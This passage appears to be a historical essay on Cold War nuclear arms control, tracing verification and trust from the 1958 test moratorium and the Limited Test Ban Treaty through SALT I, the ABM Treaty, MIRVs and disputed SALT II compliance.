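All three powers stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The halt lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspections. The Americans could not be sure that the Soviets were complying. In April 1961 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told Kennedy that detecting a small Soviet test would be a "matter of luck".

The negotiators came closest to a wider agreement in the spring of 1960. Both sides accepted a ban on all tests above ground and on underground tests above magnitude 4.75, with a temporary halt to smaller ones. Eisenhower and Khrushchev were to settle the length of the halt and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris, but Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May and the summit collapsed.

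The Soviet Union ended the moratorium openly, announcing at the end of August 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, that it would resume testing. American acoustic sensors detected the first explosion almost immediately. Moscow had plainly been preparing for some time. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a Soviet diplomat pointed out that the United States had carried out many more tests, and the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin argued that his country could not let the Americans keep their lead. The two countries carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962.

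Better detection would not have saved the moratorium, since nobody broke it in secret. If Tsarapkin's explanation was honest, Moscow had decided that an arms race was better than staying behind.

### Three visits or seven

In 1960 the Americans wanted to inspect a fifth of the unidentified seismic events above magnitude 4.75 on Soviet territory, or about 20 a year. The Soviets offered three visits, then withdrew the offer in late 1961. By then American researchers were finding that the Soviet Union had far fewer earthquakes than they had thought. The new data suggested only 10 to 15 unidentified events of that size a year, so inspecting a fifth would mean two or three visits. However, Washington had removed the magnitude threshold to ban every underground test, so smaller tremors now counted too.

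After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Khrushchev again offered two or three inspections, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four. Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. In private talks that January, American negotiators were authorized to settle for five, but the Soviets would not raise their offer and broke off the talks. In February the United States lowered its official figure to seven.

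To compare the two quotas, suppose the Soviet Union has 15 unexplained tremors in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose at random which to visit. Three visits give a 20 percent chance of reaching the test site, and seven give 47 percent. If five of the 15 are tests, the chance of reaching at least one is 74 percent with three visits and 98 percent with seven. A country that needed a series of tests would therefore run a large risk under either quota.

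These figures hold only if inspectors who reach the right place always find proof. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought in 1959 that the chance of a successful inspection was "very small". If inspectors at the right place found proof one time in ten, the chance of proving a single test would be 2 percent with three visits and 5 percent with seven. The technical case for insisting on seven was weak whether inspections worked well or badly.

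Daley is therefore right that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The American demand had already fallen from 20 inspections to seven, and critics in the Senate, where Kennedy needed a two-thirds vote, thought his terms too soft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff could also sink a treaty by testifying against it.

Khrushchev saw his offer of three inspections as a favour. He told Kennedy that inspection was unnecessary and that he had offered it only to reach agreement. In March he told the British ambassador that he would not add a single visit. The American ambassador in Moscow had reported the previous summer that Khrushchev was "obsessed with idea we want to locate his missiles", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have found the Soviet Union in a "relatively weak position", which makes this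 a clear case of the transparency–security trade-off. His fear had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way of getting "qualified observers" into the country.

In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven inspections "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), shows that the two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to fix the quota first and thought the rest would be easy, but the Western leaders would not fix it until they knew how inspections would work. Even if the two sides had compromised on five, they might still have argued over procedures.

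### A ban that needed no inspectors

In his American University address on 10 June 1963, Kennedy called for better relations with the Soviet Union and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and dropped his demand for an accompanying halt to underground tests.

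Distrust remained despite the warmer mood. When Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, arrived in Moscow in July, Khrushchev told him that he would not accept even one inspection. When Harriman assured him that the inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone, and said that he would not trust such a cat. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with it, but Khrushchev answered that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as that person looked away. Harriman recorded the exchange in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*.

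The negotiators then agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days. It leaves each party to monitor the others by its own means and does not mention inspection. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, although an American panel had warned that tests in outer space would be hard to detect. Senators accepted weaker monitoring in space than many would have accepted underground, which supports Gallagher's argument.

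Each side's ability to detect violations on its own explains what the treaty covered, but not why it was agreed in 1963. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and Kennedy and Macmillan proposed one in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev refused each time, though such tests were already easy to detect.

After the Cuban crisis, both leaders wrote of the need for progress on arms control. They also had narrower reasons to want a deal. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) describes the treaty as part of an unspoken settlement in which West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviets would leave West Berlin alone. Harriman suspected that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, with which he was quarrelling bitterly in July 1963, but admitted in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that the theory was still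 "too nebulous" to act on. The Cuban crisis was probably the main reason the two sides resumed talks, while China and Germany help to explain why Khrushchev settled for a partial ban that July. These were all reasons to fear having no agreement, and none required Khrushchev to trust Kennedy.

### The people who wanted to keep testing

Inspection may have been only part of the reason the ban did not cover underground tests. The Joint Chiefs argued in April 1963 that only "an energetic test program in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. They endorsed the limited treaty on four conditions, including an aggressive programme of underground tests. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told senators that the treaty might even widen the American lead, because the United States was better at testing underground.

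Later events make this explanation more plausible. Seismologists discovered in the early 1960s that earthquakes produce much stronger waves along the earth's surface than explosions whose waves through the earth's interior are equally strong. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. Yet the nuclear powers conducted more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the treaty. If detection had been the only obstacle, a full ban should have been within reach by about 1970.

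However, opposition from American generals cannot explain why Khrushchev refused inspectors. McNamara told Kennedy in 1962 that a full ban would probably favour the United States, and argued the next year that the risk was greater without a treaty than with one. The administration seriously wanted a comprehensive ban and was prepared to accept some cheating to get it. Opponents of a ban might well have defeated such a treaty in the Senate, but Khrushchev's refusal meant they never had to try. People who wanted to test for other reasons could also use doubts about detection as a respectable argument against a ban.

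Scientists eventually did the technical work in a better order, with joint research before treaty negotiations. In 1958 they had seven weeks and data from one underground explosion, and when they met again in late 1959 they could not agree on a joint conclusion. A later international body, the Group of Scientific Experts, spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods, and negotiators built on its work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. That treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, about as many as the experts had proposed in 1958, and for on-site inspections.

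The joint work gave diplomats a shared technical basis, but it did not settle how much verification was enough. By 2003, according to Burr and Montford, instruments had a high probability of detecting tests above one kiloton in any environment. Senate Republicans had nevertheless blocked the comprehensive test ban treaty, and George W. Bush had campaigned against it, arguing that nobody could verify or enforce it.

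## SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972

On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, which historians usually call SALT I after the talks that produced them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty kept defences against long-range missiles very small, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Like the Limited Test Ban Treaty, both relied on what each side could observe from outside the other's territory.

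### Unequal ceilings and small defences

The Interim Agreement covered intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which both sides kept mainly in underground silos, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. The text, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), barred both governments from starting new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. They could finish the silos they were already building and put newer missiles in old ones, but they could not enlarge a silo by more than 10 to 15 percent. Either side could add submarine launchers only by scrapping an equal number of older launchers, up to a fixed maximum.

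| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,607 |
| SLBM launchers at signing | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,347 |
| Most SLBM launchers allowed after scrapping older launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The agreement gives no totals for ICBM launchers, so historians' counts vary a little. The figures in the table come from Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016), while Cameron counts 1,056 American and 1,618 Soviet launchers. On either count, the Soviet Union could keep over a third more than the United States. But the freeze left out bombers, of which the United States had 576 in 1969, according to the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016). It also left out American nuclear forces based in Europe and Asia and did not limit warheads.

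Where the negotiators could not agree, each side stated its own view, which did not bind the other. The Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, counted the submarines of America's allies on the American side and declared that the higher Soviet ceiling "only partially compensates" for the imbalance. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, rejected this. Because the Soviets would not agree on a definition of a "heavy" missile, Smith announced what the United States would regard as one. He also warned the Soviets not to deploy ICBMs on mobile launchers, which the text did not forbid.

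The ABM Treaty set equal limits for both sides and had no expiry date. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (text from the Federation of American Scientists) allowed each side to defend its capital and one field of ICBM silos, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each site. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not combine to protect a whole region. Even if all 200 interceptors had hit their targets, thousands of warheads would have got through. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site each.

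Much of the treaty is meant to stop either side from getting round those numerical limits. A country might build the radars for a nationwide defence first and add the interceptors later, so new early-warning radars had to be built on the edge of its territory and face outward. Neither side could test anti-aircraft missiles against ballistic missiles, or develop defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

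Weapons that nobody had invented yet were harder to limit. According to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), a Soviet negotiator objected that no serious treaty had ever prohibited "something unknown". After two months of argument, the sides agreed to discuss limits on any future defence "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. Research on new land-based systems remained legal.

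### Watching from orbit

Both agreements contain the same verification rules. Each side would use its own national technical means, would not interfere with the other's, and would not use "deliberate concealment measures" to defeat them. A government could not legally blind a satellite or put a roof over a new silo to hide it. But it did not have to change its existing building practices, which worried the Americans. Smith stated for the record that the concealment rule was important for submarines in harbour or being fitted out.

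A Standing Consultative Commission, with members from both governments, handled disputes in private. Either side could ask it about suspicious activity or volunteer information. The commission also worked out how to dismantle old weapons. It had no power to impose sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017). A government that was not satisfied with an answer could complain, respond in kind or withdraw on six months' notice.

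The commission was useful because satellite pictures are often ambiguous. A government could use it to ask about a strange new structure before accusing anyone. According to a narrative published with the Federation of American Scientists' treaty text, whenever the United States raised a concern, the Soviets either stopped the activity or explained it. The narrative omits the large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which violated the treaty's rule on where such radars could be built.

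The negotiators mostly limited things that satellites could count, such as silos, submarines and big radars. But ease of checking did not always decide what was limited. Smith wanted to ban missile defences completely, which would have made cheating easier to spot because any test would have been a violation. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, and his deputy David Packard wanted to keep testing. *The Purposes of Arms Control* shows that they accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could go on developing its own defences.

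### What Washington expected without a deal

Soviet missile forces had grown faster than American officials predicted. In late 1966 the Pentagon expected at most about 550 Soviet ICBM launchers by the middle of 1968, according to Kieninger. A later White House staff paper, described by the Nixon Foundation, put the 1968 total at 900. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 launchers, while the United States had stopped at 1,054.

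The forecast for submarines was worse. According to the White House's *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), the Soviets were building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have 80 to 85 modern ones within five years. At 16 missiles a boat, the American standard, that would have meant about 1,300 missiles. The United States could not launch a new class of submarine before 1978, so it had no launchers to add in those five years and gave up little by agreeing to a freeze.

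These notes were talking points for selling the agreement, so the White House had reason to make the alternative look bad. It acknowledged in them that the Soviets might not have planned to build more ICBMs anyway. Burr reports that Moscow had already wanted a fleet of 62 submarines. The ceiling was about 20 submarines below the White House forecast for the Soviet fleet, but if Burr is right, it was no lower than what Moscow wanted.

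Congress was meanwhile turning against missile defence. In 1969 Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system with 12 sites around the country. The Senate split 50–50 on the first stage that August, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Laird and Packard had hoped to exploit American missile defence technology, but by the autumn they doubted that Congress would pay for more than two sites. They then favoured a strict treaty because it would hold the Soviets to the same limits that Congress set for the United States.

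By 1971 even the military case for the American sites looked weak. Two White House staff members estimated that, in a worst-case attack in 1979, a four-site Safeguard would save only about ten more American missiles than no defence. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, admitted privately that he had "no military rationale" for defending the missile fields. He still wanted the sites as a bargaining chip, according to documents Burr collected.

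Some in the White House doubted that a deal was clearly better than none. In July 1970 a Kissinger aide wrote that one forecast made him "wonder why we would want to conclude a SALT agreement at all", according to the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. Nixon called the same paper "very thoughtful". Three weeks before the signing he told Kissinger that he "couldn't care less" about SALT, and he repeatedly considered giving up the summit if it coincided with a humiliation in Vietnam.

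But Nixon did care about how failure would hurt him politically. The University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* describes growing political pressure for some kind of settlement as opposition to the Vietnam War increased. He was also about to run for re-election, and Cameron finds that he regarded the "peace issue" as unavoidable. He privately shared many of his critics' doubts about SALT but accepted it as the best deal available. Without an agreement, he would therefore have faced a political defeat at home as well as a larger Soviet arsenal.

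### What Moscow expected without a deal

The evidence about Soviet thinking is weaker because most of it comes from American observers. In 1966 the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow. When Lyndon Johnson pressed Alexei Kosygin for talks the following summer, Kosygin kept changing the subject. The Soviet Union was still far behind in missiles, and Kieninger argues that its leaders would not negotiate until it had caught up.

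By 1970 the Soviets had nearly caught up with the United States, and missile defence looked less attractive. The CIA noticed that year that they had scaled back their plans for defending Moscow, probably because they realised a determined attack could overwhelm the system. They were also competing with the United States' better electronics and computers. The National Security Archive's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) says that the wish to avoid a race in missile defences gave the Soviets a "powerful impetus" to enter the talks.

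In April 1970 the Americans offered to limit missile defences to the two capitals. Kissinger apparently expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have helped him get money from Congress for the Safeguard missile defence system, but they accepted. The Americans then spent much of the next two years trying to get better terms than they had offered. They proposed four sites for themselves and one for the Soviets, then three to one, then two to one. The Soviets rejected each proposal.

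On 30 November 1971 the Soviet delegation proposed an explicit ban on defending a country's whole territory. Smith took this as evidence that Moscow had accepted mutual deterrence. His own delegation had recognised that the Soviets might instead be offering a broad promise to avoid detailed limits on radars and future weapons. The Soviets may also have wanted to keep a small defence against China. When Kissinger reported in 1970 that they were thinking of defences against "third country attacks", Nixon wrote "very significant! China" in the margin.

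The United States feared a race in launchers, which it had stopped building, while the Soviet Union feared a race in missile defences, where American technology was ahead. Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, secretly worked out an exchange in which the two sides would negotiate a treaty on defences together with a freeze on offensive weapons. Nixon announced it on 20 May 1971.

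In April 1972 the two delegations went on a skiing trip to Lapland. On the flight back, the American diplomat Raymond Garthoff and two Soviet colleagues sketched a compromise that allowed each side two ABM sites. About a week later Brezhnev read it to Kissinger as an American proposal, and Kissinger accepted most of it. The same two Soviets wore hidden recorders when they met Americans so that their own military could be sure they had not given away secrets.

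### Several warheads on one missile

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. SALT I did not limit MIRVs, so both governments could add thousands of warheads under the freeze.

MIRVs can also make a first strike more tempting. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys 500 silos and has none left, while its victim still has 500. With eight warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 250 missiles and keep 750. Submarines would still let the victim retaliate, but a country that relies on silos has reason to fire early in a crisis. Freezing the number of launchers makes this problem worse because it also freezes the number of targets.

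American officials had foreseen this. In 1969 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Smith headed, calculated that 400 large Soviet missiles with eight warheads each could send 3,200 accurate warheads against the American ICBM force, about three for every silo. Smith proposed that both sides "stop where we are" and ban both MIRVs and missile defences. He warned that if negotiators left a weapon unrestricted, they would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

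To be verifiable, a MIRV ban had to take effect before flight testing was finished. Satellites and radars could detect the tests, but once a country had completed them, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. Kieninger reports that the United States had run seven MIRV tests of its main ICBM by June 1969 and planned 21 more over the following year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a moratorium on testing, arguing that it "implies trust, in this case of an unpredictable adversary". But a test ban required less trust than they suggested, because the United States could have watched for Soviet tests.

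The Pentagon had a better argument for keeping MIRVs. It doubted that it could monitor Soviet missile defences reliably, and MIRVs could overwhelm a hidden defence. That argument weakened once the ABM Treaty limited each side to 200 interceptors and restricted its radars.

In April 1970 the White House offered a MIRV ban that it expected Moscow to reject. It would have banned testing and deployment but not production, and it required on-site inspections, which Kissinger had added because he knew the Soviets would refuse them. The Soviets proposed a ban on production and deployment but not on testing, with no inspections. Each proposal suited the side that made it, since the Americans had already tested MIRVs and the Soviets had not.

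The episode complicates Coe and Vaynman's argument that the danger of inspection prevents agreements. Soviet fear of inspectors was real, but here the White House used it to block a limit it did not want. Kieninger calls the early Nixon years a unique opportunity to stop the race. That seems too confident, because the Soviets never raised MIRVs in the first round of talks. Even a sincere American offer would have asked them to give up MIRV testing before their first test, after the United States had already carried out many.

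Warhead numbers grew quickly. The United States put MIRVs on land-based missiles in 1970 and on submarines in 1971. In June 1972 Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the 1,710 permitted American missiles accounted for about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 Soviet ones. The Soviet Union deployed its first ICBMs with MIRVs in 1974 and then added about 500 ICBM warheads a year. Some American intelligence forecasts projected as many as 14,000 by the mid-1980s.

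Historians disagree about who gained from leaving MIRVs free. Kieninger calls the decision a self-defeating mistake because the Soviets caught up sooner than Nixon and Kissinger expected. Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* argues that it favoured the United States. In 1980, by American estimates, the Soviet Union had 75 percent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs, mostly in vulnerable silos, while the United States had 24 percent on ICBMs and half on submarines. Soviet MIRVs also lacked the accuracy to destroy American silos reliably, though Washington did not know this.

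Both views can be right, because the United States may have come out ahead militarily while American leaders, who could not measure the accuracy of Soviet missiles, became more frightened. Kissinger had assured senators in June 1972 that the American lead in warheads would last throughout the five-year agreement. A government that expects to keep its lead has less reason to fear a race, even when its own experts have worked out the consequences.

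### What détente added to the satellites

The early 1970s were also the years of détente, a deliberate easing of tension between the superpowers. The effects of détente and satellites on the 1972 agreements are easy to confuse, but the timing helps to separate them.

Politics, not satellite capability, delayed the agreement until 1972. By August 1968 the Johnson administration had an intelligence estimate of what it could monitor and a negotiating position that the Joint Chiefs had approved, and Kosygin had said he was ready to exchange views. Then the Soviet Union led an invasion of Czechoslovakia, and Johnson could not open the talks. Nixon took most of 1969 to prepare a new position.

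Détente gave both leaders a reason to conclude the agreements. Nixon wanted a successful summit, and Kissinger and Dobrynin could trade concessions through a private channel. In Moscow in April 1972, Kissinger found that Soviet hopes for the summit went "far beyond Vietnam", and it went ahead despite the escalation of the war. A 1971 agreement on Berlin had also removed an old source of crises.

But détente did not make the Soviets accept inspectors or the Americans give up MIRVs. Satellites help explain why the same leaders, in the same week, limited silos and radars but not the number of warheads inside a missile. They are only part of the explanation, because a ban on MIRV tests could also have been checked, and the White House did not want one.

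The rules against interference and concealment depended on both satellite technology and political consent. American satellites could photograph Soviet silos without Moscow's agreement, but Moscow could have tried to blind the satellites or hide its weapons. By promising not to, the Soviet government accepted that the United States would monitor its most important weapons. This was a political concession, though a smaller one than admitting inspectors, because the satellites were already overhead.

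There is little sign that détente brought trust in the strict sense. Nixon had told his advisers to assume that the Soviets would cheat, and just before the summit he still thought that only American strength kept the world from becoming entirely communist. American war plans still called for massive strikes on Soviet missile defences at the start of a nuclear war, according to the National Security Archive. The preambles of both agreements mention "the strengthening of trust between States", but as something the agreements would help bring about.

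### Stability, world order or advantage

The traditional explanation is that both governments wanted strategic stability, meaning that neither would gain from striking first or from building more weapons. This explanation fits the ABM Treaty well. Kissinger told Congress in June 1972, much as Johnson had told Kosygin in 1967, that limiting defences would weaken the incentive to build more missiles. On this reading, SALT I is a clear case of rivals cooperating because both recognised the disadvantages of an arms race.

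Nixon and Kissinger did not believe much of the case for strategic stability. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would improve the Soviet ability to retaliate after an American first strike. He worried that a president facing such retaliation might lose his nerve in a crisis. Nixon avoided the phrase "strategic stability" in his speeches on SALT. A government that put stability first would have tried harder to stop MIRVs.

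Cameron offered a broader explanation in 2020, arguing that the superpowers used arms control to protect their dominance of the international system against a possible West German bomb, the spread of nuclear weapons and growing discontent among their allies and citizens. On this account, the United States limited launchers while improving its weapons because it wanted to contain the arms race but also had to convince its allies that it could still defend them. MIRVs helped it claim that its forces were better than the Soviet ones.

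The German question explains more about the test ban than about SALT. For SALT, Cameron thinks the backlash against the Vietnam War had the most direct effect on Nixon. His account is compatible with the view that recognising the disadvantages of not signing was enough, but those disadvantages now include restless allies and unhappy voters. Including them makes the view more realistic but harder to disprove, since almost any motive for signing can count as a disadvantage of not signing.

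The historian John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* shows that several American officials sought an advantage. Laird and Packard saw the ABM Treaty as a way to hold back Soviet defences until Congress was willing to pay for American ones, so they and their allies insisted on one working site, continued testing and a right to withdraw. Smith and the State Department supported the same treaty because they thought missile defences would always be dangerous. Maurer argues that the compromise worked because it gave Smith's side immediate limits and left Laird's side options for later.

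In *Negotiating Primacy*, Cameron moves closer to this view, describing American arms control in the 1970s and 1980s as an effort to limit Soviet strengths, especially large land-based missiles, while leaving American technology unrestricted. If this is right, two rivals can make a deal in which each gives up a race it expects to lose, even if they don't fear the same thing or want a stable balance. But such an agreement lasts only as long as those expectations do, because a side that thinks it has pulled ahead will want to leave.

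American documents best support the competitive explanation, because it accounts for the MIRV decision and the demands Laird and Packard made in private. It explains Soviet behaviour less well. A government seeking only advantage might have used its lead in missile defence around Moscow to hold out for more, but the Soviets accepted tight limits almost at once. They may also have seen little difference between stability and advantage, since a ban on nationwide defences stopped both a dangerous race and an American lead.

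None of these explanations depends on trust. But the MIRV decision shows that knowing the dangers of a race is not enough to stop it. Smith's agency described them in 1969, and Laird and some of Kissinger's staff briefly agreed. Nixon went ahead with MIRVs because he thought the United States would keep its technological lead. The dangers of having no agreement led governments to accept limits when they doubted they could win the race or could not get the money to try.

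### The Senate asks for equality

Unequal ceilings were hard to defend in public. The day before the signing, Marshall Wright, an administration official who dealt with Congress, warned that it would not help to explain that the Soviets had been building missiles and the Americans had not. He thought this would persuade only "the most sophisticated 5%" of Americans, and that the rest would ask why the United States had no programme if it needed one.

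Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, led the criticism of the Interim Agreement. Congress approved the agreement in September 1972 but added his amendment asking the president to seek a permanent treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union.

Jackson had a reasonable argument. The higher Soviet ceiling was tolerable for five years because the United States had more warheads. But once Soviet missiles also carried MIRVs, their greater number and size could let them carry more warheads than the American missiles, and a temporary concession could become a lasting disadvantage. The administration had a similar worry. Smith had told the Soviets in May that the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits within five years.

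But equality also removed some of the flexibility that had made SALT I possible. The two countries had different forces, and they had reached a deal by setting the Soviet lead in launchers against American advantages in technology, bombers and bases, without agreeing what each was worth. With equal totals, they would have to decide which weapons counted. The Soviets wanted to include American nuclear forces based near their borders, the Americans refused, and two and a half years of talks had not settled the question.

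## SALT II, 1979–1986: limits kept without ratification

Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal totals at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), and up to 1,320 of these could carry MIRVs. American aircraft based near the Soviet Union did not count toward these limits. Negotiators needed another four and a half years to turn this outline into the SALT II treaty, which Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty never came into force, but both governments kept to most of its numerical limits until late 1986, through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

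### Ceilings within ceilings

The treaty set four nested ceilings. The American Presidency Project's text of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* includes the forces each government declared on the day of signing.

| | Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ICBM and SLBM launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
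| Launchers of missiles with MIRVs, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| Launchers of missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| Launchers of ICBMs with MIRVs | 820 | 550 | 608 |

To reach the ceiling of 2,250 launchers and bombers, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap 254 and the United States 33. The other ceilings left room to grow. The Soviet Union could add 212 launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs, its most threatening weapons.

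Satellites could not count warheads, so the treaty counted launchers by type. Once a country had tested a type of launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted against the MIRV ceilings, whatever was inside it. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested on that type, and no ICBM could carry more than ten. The 820 MIRVed ICBM launchers allowed to each side could hold at most 8,200 warheads, far below the 14,000 in the worst American forecasts.

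Similar rules covered aircraft. The Soviet Union promised to alter 31 tanker planes, built on the same design as one of its bombers, so that the two would look different in satellite images.

Each country could also test and deploy one new type of ICBM. A missile counted as new if it differed from existing ones in its fuel type or number of stages, or by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight is the combined weight of a missile's warheads, the equipment that aims and releases them, and any decoys.

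### A treaty that never reached a vote

SALT II relied on the same national technical means as SALT I but required more of them. Satellites could count silos, but to estimate throw-weight, American analysts needed the radio signals that missiles send to their engineers during test flights. Listening posts in northern Iran had recorded those signals from missiles launched at Tyuratam, the main Soviet test range. The Iranian revolution closed the posts early in 1979, a few months before the treaty was signed.

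The Senate debate was largely about whether the administration could detect cheating, as Coe and Vaynman note. Carter's officials conceded that the Soviets had exploited ambiguities in earlier treaties, but said that in each case either Moscow had stopped after the United States complained or later information had resolved the concern. Richard Perle, who became an assistant secretary of defence under Reagan, thought Carter had settled these complaints by accepting the violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Critics, including the Senate Armed Services Committee, found the treaty unequal and important parts of it unverifiable.

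Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the next month Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. Reagan later said that the treaty had been heading for defeat anyway. He was not a neutral judge, but even before the invasion Carter could not count on the two-thirds of the Senate needed to approve it.

### Old submarines for new

In 1980 both governments said they would observe the treaty as long as the other did. Reagan had denounced the treaty, but in May 1982, just before new arms talks, he promised not to "undercut" the SALT agreements if Moscow showed equal restraint. He later explained in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1986) that he had wanted to create an atmosphere in which the two sides could negotiate reductions. He kept the policy even after calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983.

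To stay under the ceilings, each side had to retire old weapons as it deployed new ones. *Forgoing SALT*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), found that both had generally done so (Dombey, 1986). By June 1985 the Soviet Union had dismantled 755 weapons systems and the United States 294, according to minutes published by the Office of the Historian. When Reagan asked his advisers how to answer questions about the gap, General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, explained that the United States had deployed MIRVs first, so the Soviets were now scrapping much older missiles that lacked them. That September the United States took a Poseidon missile submarine out of service because a new Trident submarine would otherwise have put the country over the limit.

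The Soviet Union did not cut its total to 2,250, since no treaty was in force to require it. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* therefore put it at least 250 over that ceiling, while the CBO treated 2,504 as the limit Moscow was observing. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Reagan in March 1986 that the Soviets were over by about two Poseidons' worth, or 32 launchers. That excess, roughly 1 percent, makes sense only against the 2,504 limit. At the same meeting, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Planning Group Meeting*, John Whitehead of the State Department disagreed, saying the Soviets had stayed within their numerical levels.

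In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the limits. On 28 November the United States equipped its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles without retiring anything in exchange, which put it one over the ceiling of 1,320. Earlier that year, Poindexter had advised Reagan in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that delaying the bomber until after the November elections would do no significant military harm.

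### Coded signals, a second missile and a radar

By early 1985 the Reagan administration had accused Moscow of 14 arms control violations, which it rated from certain to questionable. The most serious involved a radar that breached the ABM Treaty. The most serious disputes over SALT II were about test data and a new missile.

The Soviets encrypted much of the radio data from their missile tests. American receivers picked up the coded signals as soon as a missile flew, but it was hard to prove a violation because the treaty banned encryption only when it "impedes verification of compliance". To show that encrypting a particular signal did so, Washington would have had to reveal what it could intercept and how it used the data, which it wanted to keep secret.

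By encrypting data from its missile tests, the Soviet Union could hide the features that made a missile "new", though it gained no extra weapons. When the Pentagon proposed encrypting American test data in reply, no agency favoured doing so for the next Trident missile. William Casey, the director of the CIA, warned that the United States would be giving up a moral advantage.

The disputed missile was the SS-25, which the Soviets first tested in early 1983. They later named the SS-24 as their one permitted new type and described the SS-25 as a modernised version of the old SS-13. American intelligence concluded from more than 20 test flights that the SS-25 was a completely different missile from the SS-13. Gertz (1986) reported that it could carry 50 percent more weight than the SS-13, when the treaty allowed a difference of 5 percent. Reagan called the SS-25 a "clear and irreversible violation"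 in June 1985.

The SS-25 added to Soviet forces, but it was less of a threat to American silos than the SS-24, a ten-warhead missile that the treaty allowed. The SS-25's mobile launcher made it hard to destroy, but with a single warhead it could not threaten several silos at once. By then the United States was developing a second new ICBM, the small missile known as Midgetman, which SALT II would also have prohibited.

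In July 1983, an American satellite first detected a ten-storey radar that the Soviets had been building for several years near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required it to be on the edge of the country, but it was almost 3,000 miles from the border it faced. Cloud and the long northern winter nights had helped to hide it. Few treaty violations would be easier to spot than a building that size, so the delay is a reason not to assume that satellites detect everything promptly.

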